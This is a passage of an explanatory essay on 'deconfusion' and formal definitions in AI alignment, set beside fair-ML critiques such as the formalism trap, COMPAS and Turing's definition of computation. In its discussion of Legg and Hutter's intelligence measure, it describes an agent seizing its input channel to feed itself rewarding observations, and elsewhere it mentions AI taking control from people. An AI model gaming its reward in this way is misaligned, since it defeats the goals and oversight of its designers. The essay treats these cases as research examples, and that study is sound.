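# Deconfusion research and the defense of formal alignment theory

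## Formal definitions in alignment and fairness research

AI alignment is usually described as the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what people intend, or to act in line with what people value (*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, 2026). Problems often arise when engineers use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal they care about. A company may want its recommendation system to benefit users, but it can't measure benefit directly, so it counts the minutes users spend on the platform. Content that leaves people angry or addicted can then score well merely because it holds their attention, as Levine points out in *Math for AI Safety* (2026). *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as this gap between the true objective and the proxy. Soares and Fallenstein (2014),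 in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, instead reserve the word "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

Research on fairness in machine learning ("fair-ML") deals with systems that score or sort people. A court may use one to help decide whom to release before trial, an employer to sift résumés, and a bank to predict who will default on a loan. These systems learn from past records and can reproduce whatever prejudice shaped those records. Fair-ML researchers try to measure this unfairness and build fairer systems.

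Researchers in both fields began with an everyday word and soon wanted a formula for it. In fair-ML, the reason was mostly practical. A learning algorithm works on quantities, so anyone who wants a fair classifier has to express fairness as a quantity, such as a penalty weighed against accuracy. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes the routine that followed, in which researchers chose a definition of fairness and then either optimized for it or adjusted the training data until the classifier satisfied it.

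Alignment researchers sought formal definitions because they distrusted testing. A system more capable than its designers may find strategies that no test anticipated, so Soares and Fallenstein want to know precisely both what problem the system is meant to solve and why it should be expected to solve it. They use chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while no chess move determines the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. The full tree is far too large to build, but someone who understands the idea, unlike Poe, knows what a practical chess program is approximating.

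### Terms

An *agent* is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Agency comes in degrees: a thermostat barely qualifies, a chess program does better, a person better still. A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by how probable the action makes that outcome:

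EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o), summing over all outcomes o.

Suppose the chance of rain is 30 percent, and a walker values a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, a soaking at 0, and a walk with an umbrella at 8 in any weather. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is less than 8, so the walker should carry it.

The last term comes from the social study of technology. A *sociotechnical system* combines technical parts and people, and needs both in order to work. For example, software that scores defendants' risk is the technical part of a sociotechnical system that also includes the judge who reads the score and the court that acts on it.

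### A short timeline

Mathematical definitions of fairness multiplied during the 2010s. Some started from law. Michael Feldman and colleagues, for example, based a formal measure of bias on a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline, under which a hiring test looks suspect if one group passes at less than 80 percent of the rate of the most successful group. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will offend again, had different error rates for Black and white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, used a different definition of fairness and replied that the scores were equally accurate for both groups.

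MIRI began its own programme of definitions in the mid-2010s. *Our new technical research agenda overview*, published on 23 December 2014, listed six supporting papers on subjects ranging from decision theory to *corrigibility*, an AI system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by its overseers. In 2016 MIRI retitled the agenda to distinguish it from a second one, and the new title gave this line of work its name, *agent foundations*. It is mathematical research on what agents are and how they could reason, decide and stay aligned.

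In a 2018 post for MIRI, Nate Soares described such work as *deconfusion*, research meant to let people think about a topic without talking nonsense. He held that nobody can safely aim a powerful system using concepts too muddled to state. In 2019, Selbst and colleagues named five "abstraction traps", errors that designers make when they leave the social setting out of their model. One is the *formalism trap*, the mistake of treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a social concept such as fairness. They were criticizing fairness metrics and did not discuss agent foundations, but their objection also applies to any field that defines a human concept in symbols.

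### Turing's definition of computation

*Formalization* means replacing an informal concept with a mathematical object about which one can prove theorems. The work has four steps:

1. Pick out an informal concept.
2. Choose a mathematical object to stand for it.
3. Prove something about the object.
4. Read the result back into the world.

Alan Turing's definition of computation is about as good an example as there is of all four going well.

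Logicians of the 1920s wanted a mechanical method for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some") is provable. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called this the main problem of mathematical logic in 1928, and they expected someone to find the method. If someone had, colleagues could have checked it without a general definition of "method". But proving that *no* method exists requires a claim about every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, so the word needs a precise definition. The informal idea was an "effective" method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes as a finite list of exact instructions that gives the result in a finite number of steps, that a person could carry out with paper and pencil, and that demands no insight or ingenuity. The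 last condition is imprecise because it leaves open what counts as ingenuity.

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated by rule for a living. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) asked what such a person can do at a single moment. The computer writes on squared paper, though a strip of squares would serve as well as a page. The stock of symbols must be finite, because in an infinite stock some would differ too slightly to tell apart. The computer can also take in only a limited number of squares at a glance, just as a reader can't tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The computer's states of mind are finite in number too. For readers who found "state of mind" too vague, Turing imagined a computer who stops after every step and replaces the state of mind with a written note on how to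 resume.

A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, a finite set of internal states, and a table of rules. For each state and scanned symbol, the table specifies what the machine writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state comes next. A table with four states is enough to make the machine print 0 and 1 alternately forever, skipping a square after each digit.

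Turing showed how to encode any machine's table of instructions as a whole number, so that one machine can read another's number off its tape and simulate it. A machine is "circle-free" if it prints digits forever. If some machine D could decide whether a given number encodes a circle-free machine, one could build a machine H that runs D on 1, 2, 3 and so on. Whenever D outputs yes, H simulates the encoded machine far enough to copy one of its digits: the first digit of the first circle-free machine, the second digit of the second, and so on. H is therefore circle-free too, because D always produces an output and a circle-free machine always has a next digit to copy.

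But H also has a number. When H reaches that number, D must answer yes, and H must copy out a digit of its own output. To find that digit, H has to imitate itself, including the step where it looks for that digit, so it never finds it. H is therefore stuck after all, which is a contradiction, so D cannot exist. Turing then showed that no machine can tell in general whether a given machine ever prints a 0. For any machine, one can write a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0, so no machine can decide which formulas are provable.

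Turing's theorem is about machines, but Hilbert had asked about methods. To connect the two, we need the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any effective method. Logicians now call this the Church-Turing thesis, because Alonzo Church had independently put forward an equivalent claim using quite different mathematics. The converse, that anything a Turing machine does can be done by an effective method, is easy to show, since a patient person can work through any machine's table by hand. Several kinds of evidence support the thesis itself. Turing proved that his machines can compute large classes of familiar numbers, including π and e. Church, Turing and several later logicians also defined computability in very different ways, yet their definitions pick out exactly the same functions. That agreement is impressive but not conclusive, as Georg Kreisel observed, since all the definitions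 might share one systematic error.

Kurt Gödel found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's definition. The two definitions cover the same functions, so his preference can't have depended on which functions they included. Turing had given a reason, based on what human computers do, to think that his definition matched the informal concept of computability. Even so, Turing called all such arguments "appeals to intuition", and later described a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition". Emil Post objected to Church's presenting the match as a definition, because that hides a hypothesis which people ought to keep checking. Despite these reservations, the result influenced Hilbert and Ackermann, who cut the sentence predicting a decision method when they revised their textbook in 1938.

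### Where each step can fail

A researcher can go wrong at the outset by using one word for several concepts, since a theorem about one may have no bearing on the others. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three ideals behind "AI alignment": that a system reliably does the task its users set, that its use does not worsen harmful trends in society, and that a very capable system does not pursue goals that would lead it to take control from people. These ideals can conflict. Someone worried about misinformation will welcome a model that makes fewer things up, but someone worried about a takeover may object that the same change makes the model more competent, and so more dangerous without other safeguards. "Misalignment" is also used in different senses, according to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), with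 some writers applying it to any departure from a specified target, harmful or not, and others to harmful results.

A formal definition can also fail to capture a concept that is clear enough. Before 1936, a natural candidate for defining the effectively calculable functions was the class of *primitive recursive* functions, roughly those computable with loops whose length is fixed before they start. But in 1928 Ackermann had described a function outside this class that a person can calculate by rule. An example in alignment is the universal measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined in 2007, which scores an agent by the reward it collects across a vast range of possible environments. Soares and Fallenstein admire the measure, but they note that it computes the reward from what the agent observes. An agent could therefore score very highly by seizing control of its input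 channel and feeding itself rewarding observations. Scoring the state of the world instead creates another difficulty, because people state their goals in terms such as "money" or "flourishing humans", and someone has to identify those things in a model written in terms of physics.

A proof fails most obviously when a step lacks support. One of Church's arguments for the Church-Turing thesis required every rule of a certain logic to be recursive, which Church more or less stipulated. A correct proof of the wrong statement is harder to notice. Levine imagines a software tool that returns a formally checked proof of an inequality weaker than the one the mathematician wanted. Something like this has happened with the Church-Turing thesis. In 2008 Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich derived a proposition from four axioms and called it Church's thesis, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy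 notes, the proposition does not mention effective calculability.

People can be tempted to claim too much at the last step. Turing analyzed what a person can calculate by rote, yet the computer scientist Allen Newell took his analysis to fix the limits of all machines, and the philosopher John Searle took the thesis to imply that a digital computer can simulate a brain. Either claim may be true, but Turing's argument supports neither. Soares recalls a worse case from conversations about AI risk around 1998. People would argue that nothing could be dangerously smarter than a human because humans are Turing-complete, meaning that a person with enough paper can imitate any computation. But that premise concerns what a person could work out with unlimited time and paper, not how fast or how well anyone thinks.

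In a more practical example from fair machine learning, a vendor may prove that racial disparity will stay below some figure if a court applies certain thresholds to the vendor's risk scores. But Selbst and colleagues point out that judges follow the scores in some cases and overrule them in others. The proof covers only the software, so the figure may not hold for the judges' actual decisions about whom to jail or release, and the court's fairness depends on those decisions.

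Turing's success may not carry over to "agent", "goal" or "fair", because his was in some ways an easy case. Logicians already used "effective" as a technical word and agreed about most examples, and nobody stood to lose a job or their liberty over where the line fell. Defenders of deconfusion expect at least some of the concepts in alignment to yield to the same treatment. Their critics expect most of them to behave like fairness, where people disagree about the concept itself and choosing a definition settles the disagreement in somebody's favour. Levine, who is recruiting mathematicians to define an AI system's goals and beliefs, leaves the question of what AI ought to do to a wider discussion that includes ethics and politics. Defenders and critics disagree about whether formal definitions make the concepts of alignment fit to build on or replace them with something else.

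## The case for formal definitions: deconfusion

Nate Soares set out the main argument for deconfusion in the 2018 post that defined the word. "Optimization" here means pushing some part of the world towards outcomes that rank high by some standard, and "aiming" means getting a system to push towards the outcomes its builders chose. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A smarter-than-human AI would bring enormous optimization to bear, and the stronger the optimization, the more precisely people must aim it.
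2. Today's concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" can't support that precision, even in the hands of researchers who care about safety.
3. People can build a very capable AI without better concepts.
4. Researchers should therefore improve the concepts before anyone builds such a system.

### The premises

An imprecise goal does little harm while an AI system is weak. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, explains why in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). Suppose people label outcomes as good or bad and train an AI to seek the good ones. What looks good to people usually is good, so the AI does well at first. But if it searches hard enough, it will also find outcomes that only look good. In a story Wentworth retells, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made, so it made tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, it made lumps of steel. This is Goodhart's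 law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it.

Wentworth thinks a good enough definition can escape Goodhart's law. His example is a secure device that leaks a faint radio signal. The designers want the leak to reveal nothing, so they make sure it has zero correlation with the signals inside. Correlation, however, only detects straight-line relationships. Let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leak be Y = X². The correlation is zero, because the cases −1 and 1 cancel out, yet a spy who picks up Y = 0 knows X exactly. Claude Shannon's *mutual information* catches the problem:

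I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the average number of bits someone needs to communicate X, and H(X | Y) is the number still needed if the listener already knows Y. Here H(X) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A spy who sees Y = 1, which happens two thirds of the time, needs one more bit to tell −1 from 1, so H(X | Y) is about 0.67. The difference, about 0.92 bits, is the mutual information, or how much the leak reveals about X. If the designers reduce it to zero, no analysis of the leak will reveal anything about X, however clever the spy. Wentworth calls a definition that holds up under this kind of pressure the "True Name" of a concept.

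Even this definition suits some purposes better than others. Zero mutual information guarantees secrecy, but practical secrecy doesn't require it. In most modern encryption, the coded message determines the original in principle, so the two share plenty of mutual information. The original stays secret because nobody can do the calculation needed to recover it fast enough. The example also shows that some everyday concepts have robust definitions, but not that "aiming" is one of them.

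Soares's main evidence that today's concepts fall short is the trouble he has using them. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go, seem unlikely to take over the world even with absurd amounts of computing power, partly because they don't reason about the real world. But what does it mean to reason about the real world? It can't require knowing the true laws of physics, since people in antiquity reasoned well without the idea of a physical law. It might mean building a small model of reality, but then why does a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits count as such a model when a chessboard doesn't? Soares suspects that these questions are confused.

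This is good evidence that the concept is unclear, but weaker evidence that engineers need it clarified. Wentworth concedes that competition and reputation gave people decent nails long before economists had a formal theory of markets. Likewise, the one-time pad, a cipher with a random key as long as the message, was secure before anyone could prove it. Wentworth replies that people also got markets and encryption wrong repeatedly, sometimes disastrously, because without a theory it is hard to tell which parts of a working system are essential. Wentworth also argues that failures of powerful AI would look like successes at first. The reply depends on this last claim, because if developers can spot an AI's mistakes early and undo them, they can learn to aim it as merchants learned to run markets.

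The premise that capability can come without understanding has held up best. Soares's evidence was evolution, which produced human intelligence with no model of what it was doing. It also produced creatures whose goals only roughly match the "target" of spreading their genes. Humans, for example, use birth control. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* describes a similar situation in AI research, where researchers once hoped for a working theory of cognition but most engineers now train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *What just happened?* (2026) that developers have come much closer to human-level general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

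The conclusion also requires that researchers can find better concepts in time and that developers can use them. Soares argues for starting early because some confusions can't be resolved until others have been, so adding researchers later would not make up for the lost years. But if developers build capable AI without waiting for the theory, the theory may arrive too late or apply to a kind of AI that nobody is building. Ngo thinks that both MIRI and Paul Christiano, who favoured working with existing methods, overlooked the possibility that developers might build a general AI without understanding intelligence, and that others might then use an understanding of intelligence to align it. Ngo now supports agent foundations for that reason.

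### Rockets and cannonballs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, illustrated the argument in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue that MIRI published in October 2018. Its characters live in a world that has aeroplanes but lacks calculus and Newtonian mechanics. Alfonso thinks a pilot who wants to reach the Moon should point the craft at it and steer. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, replies that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at any celestial destination, so it makes little difference who launches one.

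Beth's institute studies how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever, which it calls the "tiling positions" problem. Alfonso objects that nobody will ever reach the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but she is alarmed that no one can solve the problem, because anyone who could plot a Moon landing would find it easy. She uses cannons because mathematicians already have good tools for them.

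In our world, Newtonian mechanics supplies the answer. The ball falls as it flies forward, and at the right speed the ground curves away just as fast as the ball drops. Setting the acceleration of gravity, g, equal to the acceleration needed to stay on a circle of radius R gives

g = v²/R, so v = √(gR) ≈ 7.9 kilometres per second.

Nobody has built that cannon, but engineers use the same mechanics to plan the paths of spacecraft. Beth warns Alfonso several times against drawing "much too straight a line" from the institute's mathematics to future rocket designs.

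Beth also wants mathematics because it can make ideas precise enough for people to correct each other. One person can say what a design will do in a certain situation, another can show that it will do something else, and the first can admit the mistake and look for a fix. Alfonso's plan is too vague for this, because he can answer any fault Beth finds by saying that his rocket won't do that.

Beth says she aims to raise the chance of success above roughly zero. She doesn't expect certainty, since a theorem about a rocket in a vacuum can't guarantee a landing. But she also makes a much stronger claim, that a rocket will definitely fail in practice unless someone can explain rigorously why it should work in principle. This is false of engineering in general, since people ran steam engines before they had thermodynamics. It may hold for unusually difficult projects where mistakes can't be corrected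 once the project is under way. Beth believes rocketry is one of these, and readers know she is right because they know how the physics turns out. Nobody has the equivalent knowledge about AI. The dialogue therefore shows vividly what it would be like to lack a basic concept, but it gives no evidence that AI researchers lack one.

The analogy leaves out other difficulties too. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that Newtonian mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but far from sufficient, and that many of the remaining problems were at least as hard. An earlier version of the comparison, on the Future of Life Institute's website, distinguishes between safely reaching escape velocity, choosing where to land, and finding a way to get there. MIRI's research corresponds to finding the way. Critics from fairness research are more concerned with choosing where to land, and the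 comparison is least helpful there because everyone in the dialogue can see the Moon and agrees on which object it is.

### What the theories are for

Soares distinguished theory from design, as Beth does. He wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using MIRI's theories in their work, and that "they're not supposed to". One such theory, logical induction, concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. He was excited because a few years earlier no one could write down any theory of the subject, and now someone could. He counted this as a reduction in confusion whether or not anyone ever ran the algorithm.

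He also conceded that the case for such work rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. This is a weakness because outsiders have to rely largely on the researchers' own sense of whether they are less confused. Engineers can find out that a design is bad by building it, but a theory that nobody is meant to use yet isn't tested that way.

Soares did describe what a useful result might look like. Computers normally round numbers as they calculate, and the errors can build up unnoticed. In *interval arithmetic*, the program keeps a lower and an upper bound instead. Given a number between 2 and 3, it might report that the square root lies between 1.41 and 1.74. The user then knows how large the error could be, though the calculation is no faster. A theory of alignment might likewise help people aim AI systems without making the systems more powerful.

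It might also turn out more like probability theory, which people can ignore when they build an image classifier but which was central to how researchers developed machine learning. Better concepts could then speed up development of the dangerous technology they were meant to control. Soares took this risk seriously enough that MIRI stopped publishing most of its new results by default.

### Infinity, electromagnetism and calculus

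Soares uses historical examples to argue that deconfusion happens and that it spreads. When he was ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By twenty he had resolved the puzzle by learning concepts that Georg Cantor and others developed in the nineteenth century.

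Cantor defined two collections as having the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. If we add eight new objects to the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can pair the new objects with the numbers 1 to 8, then the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on forever. Nothing is left over, so adding eight has not changed the size. Subtracting infinity from infinity fails because it has no single answer. Removing all the even numbers leaves infinitely many numbers, while removing every number above 8 leaves only eight. A student can learn this in an afternoon without being nearly as good a mathematician as Cantor, which illustrates Soares's point that once someone has cleared up a confusion, others can avoid it.

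His second example is Michael Faraday, who discovered a wide range of electromagnetic effects but could convey his intuitions only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and, as Soares tells it, expressed the intuitions in three lines. In fact, Maxwell's 1865 paper had twenty equations, which Oliver Heaviside and others later condensed into the familiar four. Soares also mentions Archimedes, who did useful work in what is now integral and differential calculus many centuries before anyone could teach calculus.

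Soares claims that formalization let other researchers share Archimedes' and Faraday's intuitions accurately, and that the fields could then build on them properly and quickly. Neither case shows that informal concepts are useless, since both men made a lot of progress without the formal theory.

A sceptic can object that these examples are skewed towards success because failed formalisms drop out of the textbooks. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted vortices in the ether, a fluid then thought to fill space. The theory prompted years of serious mathematical work and contributed to the study of knots, but it was wrong about atoms. Someone who drew their examples from such cases would have a much lower opinion of formalization.

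Thomas Kwa gives another unfavourable case in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*. In the 1940s and 1950s, many scientists tried to explain life from first principles. John von Neumann designed a self-reproducing machine and reasoned that heredity must be digital to allow error correction, but he got no further. Francis Crick, Rosalind Franklin and James Watson found the structure of DNA with the help of crystallography. Kwa adds that nearly all progress in biochemistry since then has come from experiment.

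A commenter replied that theory had guided the search. In 1944 Erwin Schrödinger argued that the hereditary molecule had to be an "aperiodic crystal", stable enough to last and irregular enough to carry information, and the discoverers of DNA's structure acknowledged his influence. Another reader objected that DNA in living cells isn't a crystal. Schrödinger seems to have been right about what the molecule had to do, but his description of what it was seems wrong, or at least imprecise. Kwa thinks that physics and biology both needed better theory most in an early period, and that they are now limited more by experiment and engineering.

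Defenders of deconfusion can reply to the objection about forgotten failures that their argument never required most formalisms to succeed. If aiming a powerful AI takes better concepts, a long record of failed attempts suggests that the task is harder but no less necessary. A failed attempt also uses little more than some researchers' time, whereas everyone can use a successful result. This answers the objection to trying, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the chance of success before capable AI arrives, and neither does a list of famous successes.

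### Deconfusion without mathematics

On the *Deconfusion* page of LessWrong, a forum where many of these researchers debate, the word has a narrow sense, which refers to the branch of alignment research that Soares described, and a broad sense, which applies to any subject. Adam Shimi, who has worked on deconfusion full time, defends a broad account in which deconfusion means explaining a confusing idea in terms of ideas people understand better, always with some application in mind. Curiosity can count as an application, and so can cooking. Shimi once took a class in which the chef explained what different techniques do to food, and he still used the explanation years later.

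The application matters because it determines when the researcher can stop. Shimi is looking only for a version of "goal" or "optimization" that works for the application, not for the essence of the idea. Sometimes that takes a formula, but a list of clear examples may be enough. In other cases the researcher needs a new vocabulary, or notices that another field has already solved the problem under a different name. Shimi's account therefore includes people who work on today's neural networks and have no interest in a complete mathematical theory of agency.

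On the opposing view, a fully deconfused concept will, almost by definition, have a natural formalization. Yudkowsky's test is whether a person understands a property well enough to write a computer program that has it. The program may be useless, but writing it checks whether the person understands the property as well as they believe. A formalism that looks premature or unnecessary may have served the same purpose.

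Shimi accepts nearly all of this, including the claim that anyone who had completely deconfused a concept could write it down as a mathematical model. The remaining disagreement is about work that stops short of that point, which Shimi thinks is often useful and easily undervalued. Both sides may be accepting the claim about complete deconfusion too readily. If full deconfusion implies formalization "almost by definition", then no concept could count as a counterexample. Someone who had thought hard about fairness and concluded that no formula captures it would still be considered confused.

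### Warnings from practitioners

Shimi, a deconfusion researcher who trained in theoretical computer science, describes two traps in this work. One is to rush from an unclear discussion to an ad hoc definition and then study the definition. Mathematics feels like real work, and in their relief at doing some, researchers forget to check whether the definition fits the idea they started with. Shimi made this mistake in a formal account of what makes a system goal-directed, and Wentworth pointed it out.

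The other trap is to judge the result by mathematicians' standards. Mathematicians prize elegance and general theorems, and many admire sophisticated machinery. In Shimi's experience, most good deconfusion needs only basic objects such as graphs and probability distributions, and a model is worse if it gains elegance by losing a crucial detail. A mathematician may also start from axioms that reflect nothing in the world, whereas a scientist can test a theory against new observations. *Agent foundations*, an essay by a researcher in the field, describes the work as fitting neither approach, which helps explain why standards borrowed from other fields suit it poorly. Shimi directs his warning at people who already love formalism, and he thinks philosophers and most social scientists should try building more mathematical models.

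To tell whether a definition is ad hoc, Wentworth treats the intuitive reasons for it as a set of equations and checks whether the definition is the only solution. One reason to measure information by correlation is that independent variables have zero correlation. But the correlation between eˣ and eʸ also has that property, as do countless other formulas, so the reason doesn't determine which one to use. Shannon's reason, that information is the number of bits a listener is spared, leads to one formula. If many definitions satisfy the reasons, a researcher who picks one has little cause to expect it to behave as the original concept would in a new situation.

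To find better reasons, Wentworth advises formalizing the concept for one particular use at a time before trying to unify the results. He doesn't expect a good definition from fewer than three use cases, and compares the process to finding a point on a map by triangulation. The cases should differ as much as possible while still seeming to involve the same phenomenon. But in *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?*, Wentworth (2024) tells writers who aren't doing mathematics to drop their definitions and give a few examples instead.

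*Math that clicks* adds that we should also be able to recover the intuition from the mathematics. Suppose someone defines gaining information about a hypothesis as an increase in its probability. This definition fits familiar cases, such as being told a friend's address. But it also implies that a detective who finds proof of a suspect's innocence gains no information about the hypothesis that the suspect is guilty.

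All these checks compare a definition with people's intuitions about the concept. When a reader asked Wentworth why only one definition should fit those intuitions, he answered that a family of definitions might fit, and that if the concept itself is vague, mathematicians can represent the vagueness with tools such as probability. This works for a concept that is vague in roughly the same way for everyone, but when people's firm intuitions conflict, as they do over fairness, no definition can fit them all.

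## The case against: definitions that distort or are not needed

In the COMPAS dispute, the same score was fair under one reasonable definition of fairness and unfair under another. Selbst and colleagues argue that mathematics can't determine which definition to use. They also raise the possibility that none of the definitions is right.

### The formalism trap

A system that sorts people can wrongly flag someone (a false positive) or wrongly pass over someone (a false negative). When software screens résumés for good candidates, a false negative ends a candidate's chances, while a false positive leads to an unnecessary interview. When software scores defendants for risk, a false positive can keep a harmless person in jail. An employer and a court therefore have reason to equalize different error rates across groups, and in most realistic cases no score can satisfy every definition of fairness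 at once. The choice of definition depends on people's views about hiring and jailing, which cannot be derived from a theorem.

The deeper worry is that fairness is procedural, contextual and contestable, and that reducing it to a formula removes all three properties. Selbst and colleagues illustrate these properties mainly with examples from American discrimination law.

Fairness is procedural because it often depends on how someone reached a decision. An employer who fires a worker because of her race breaks the law, but the same employer may be free to fire her for being late. She loses her job either way, so a formula that uses only outcomes can't distinguish the two cases. The formal measure that Feldman and colleagues based on the 80 percent guideline has a similar problem, because it covers only the first step of a legal dispute. Suppose 60 of every 100 men pass a hiring test but only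 40 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 67 percent of the men's, which is below the 80 percent threshold, so the test looks suspect. The employer can still defend it as related to the job and necessary for the business, and the plaintiff can answer that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminated less.

Context matters because people draw distinctions all the time, and most are harmless. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that "discrimination" in the usual sense means *wrongful* discrimination, and that people can tell which distinctions are wrongful only from a culture's history and habits. Legal rules partly reflect this context, differing between race and disability, between schools and housing, and between public bodies and private firms.

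Finally, fairness is contestable. Legislators and judges change its legal definition, and campaigners change what the public will accept. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called such concepts "essentially contested". Selbst and colleagues think a liberal society depends on people being free to argue about them, so a designer who fixes one definition in code takes a side without any public process.

Some of these properties are harder to formalize than others. The legal procedure is itself a series of rules, and a richer formula could take context and the employer's reasons as inputs, though someone would still have to judge what those reasons were. Contestability is harder, because even a formula that everyone accepts now becomes a problem if nobody can change it later. But legislators write exact definitions into statutes and then amend them, so the argument from contestability is strongest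 against definitions that the people affected can't see or revise.

The other four traps are leaving out the people who act on a system's output (framing), reusing a tool where its assumptions don't hold (portability), overlooking how a tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it (ripple effect), and assuming that the best remedy involves technology (solutionism).

### Rhetorical closure

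Selbst and colleagues use the work of the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker to explain how a field falls into the formalism trap. In Pinch and Bijker's account, a new technology starts out in many versions because different groups want it to solve different problems. This period ends in *closure*, when the groups that matter consider the problem solved. In *rhetorical closure*, they simply describe the problem as solved and move on, sometimes after redefining it to fit a solution they already have.

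Without any bad intent, fair-ML researchers could assume that fairness has a mathematical definition, build a system that meets one, and conclude that the system is fair, but the people who complained about the court may be no better off. The researchers also become "accidental kingmakers", since their definitions tend to address the concerns of groups they already talk to. Companies that sell risk scores are eager to have the question settled, and defendants have little say in it.

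Shimi, a deconfusion researcher, describes nearly the same mistake in warning about ad hoc definitions. Shimi's remedy is to return to the original idea and model it better. Selbst and colleagues doubt that better mathematics would be enough, because the trouble also lies in who gets to decide what the problem is.

They do not reject mathematics. Two of them, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, helped write the formal measure of the 80 percent guideline that the paper criticizes. They want researchers to ask first whether anyone should build the tool, and to compare it with alternatives such as releasing everyone charged with a nonviolent crime. If a court does adopt a risk score, they suggest an interpretable model, a formal way for defence lawyers to challenge its results, and a visible record of the value judgments behind it.

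### What a definition can still do

Other fairness researchers see more value in formal work. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020) argue that a definition can be useful even if it solves nothing. They accept that software can't solve injustice by itself, and that a technical fix can distract from a larger reform. Equalizing college admissions, for instance, can distract from the harder task of improving high schools in poor neighbourhoods.

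Measures can be useful for diagnosis. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that several commercial facial analysis systems performed significantly worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported improvements, and further research and advocacy led some governments to restrict facial recognition. Buolamwini and Gebru needed a clear measure of error but not a complete theory of fairness, much as a doctor can use a thermometer without defining health. The danger is that people start to aim for the measure itself, which is known as Goodhart's law. Some employers have come to treat the 80 percent guideline this way.

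Formal work can also serve as rebuttal, by showing that an entire approach can't deliver what its promoters promise. Some rebuttals rest on expert judgment, as when computing scholars told the US immigration enforcement agency that no computational method could reliably assess whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society". The agency later abandoned its plan. Other rebuttals are theorems, such as the proof that a well-calibrated risk score must produce unequal error rates when two groups differ in how often they reoffend. Critics of formalization need formal definitions for this second kind of rebuttal, because nobody can prove that every possible score fails without first defining success, just as Turing couldn't rule out every method without defining "method". Selbst and colleagues cite results of this kind when they say that definitions of fairness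 conflict irreconcilably.

A rebuttal can backfire by encouraging people to fix the thing it criticizes. The sociologist Kevin Haggerty noticed that when opponents of surveillance cameras kept pointing out how badly the cameras worked, they invited someone to make better ones. Nabil Hassein made the related point that making facial recognition equally accurate for every race is very different from keeping it away from the police.

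Abebe and colleagues also see political value in having to state a goal exactly. Pretrial tools often predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, but the law at a bail hearing concerns the narrower risk that the defendant will flee or hurt someone. Many people miss hearings because they lack transport or mistake the date. A judge with a private impression of "risk" could conflate the two for years. Once a programmer has to specify which outcome the tool predicts, a defence lawyer can object to that choice.

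Even a modest aim such as "protect families from financial ruin" hides a choice. Suppose a city can subsidize one of two households:

| | Risk of ruin without subsidy | Risk with subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Household A | 50% | 10% |
| Household B | 80% | 70% |

Helping A leaves an expected 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 ruined households, against 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 for helping B. A city that wants the fewest ruined households should therefore help A, but one that wants to reduce the risk of the worst-off household should help B, which lowers the highest risk from 80 to 70 percent. In an earlier study of income shocks, Abebe and co-authors showed that switching between two such goals can reverse the entire order in which households should get help.

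In these cases, a formula starts an argument that vague language had postponed. A formula can also end an argument, through rhetorical closure. Which of these happens depends a good deal on whether outsiders can see the formula and have any power to change it. Abebe and colleagues concede that outsiders often can't.

### From fairness to alignment

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) brought this kind of criticism to AI safety in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. They criticize value alignment, which they say assumes that human values already have a precise structure for a machine to discover.

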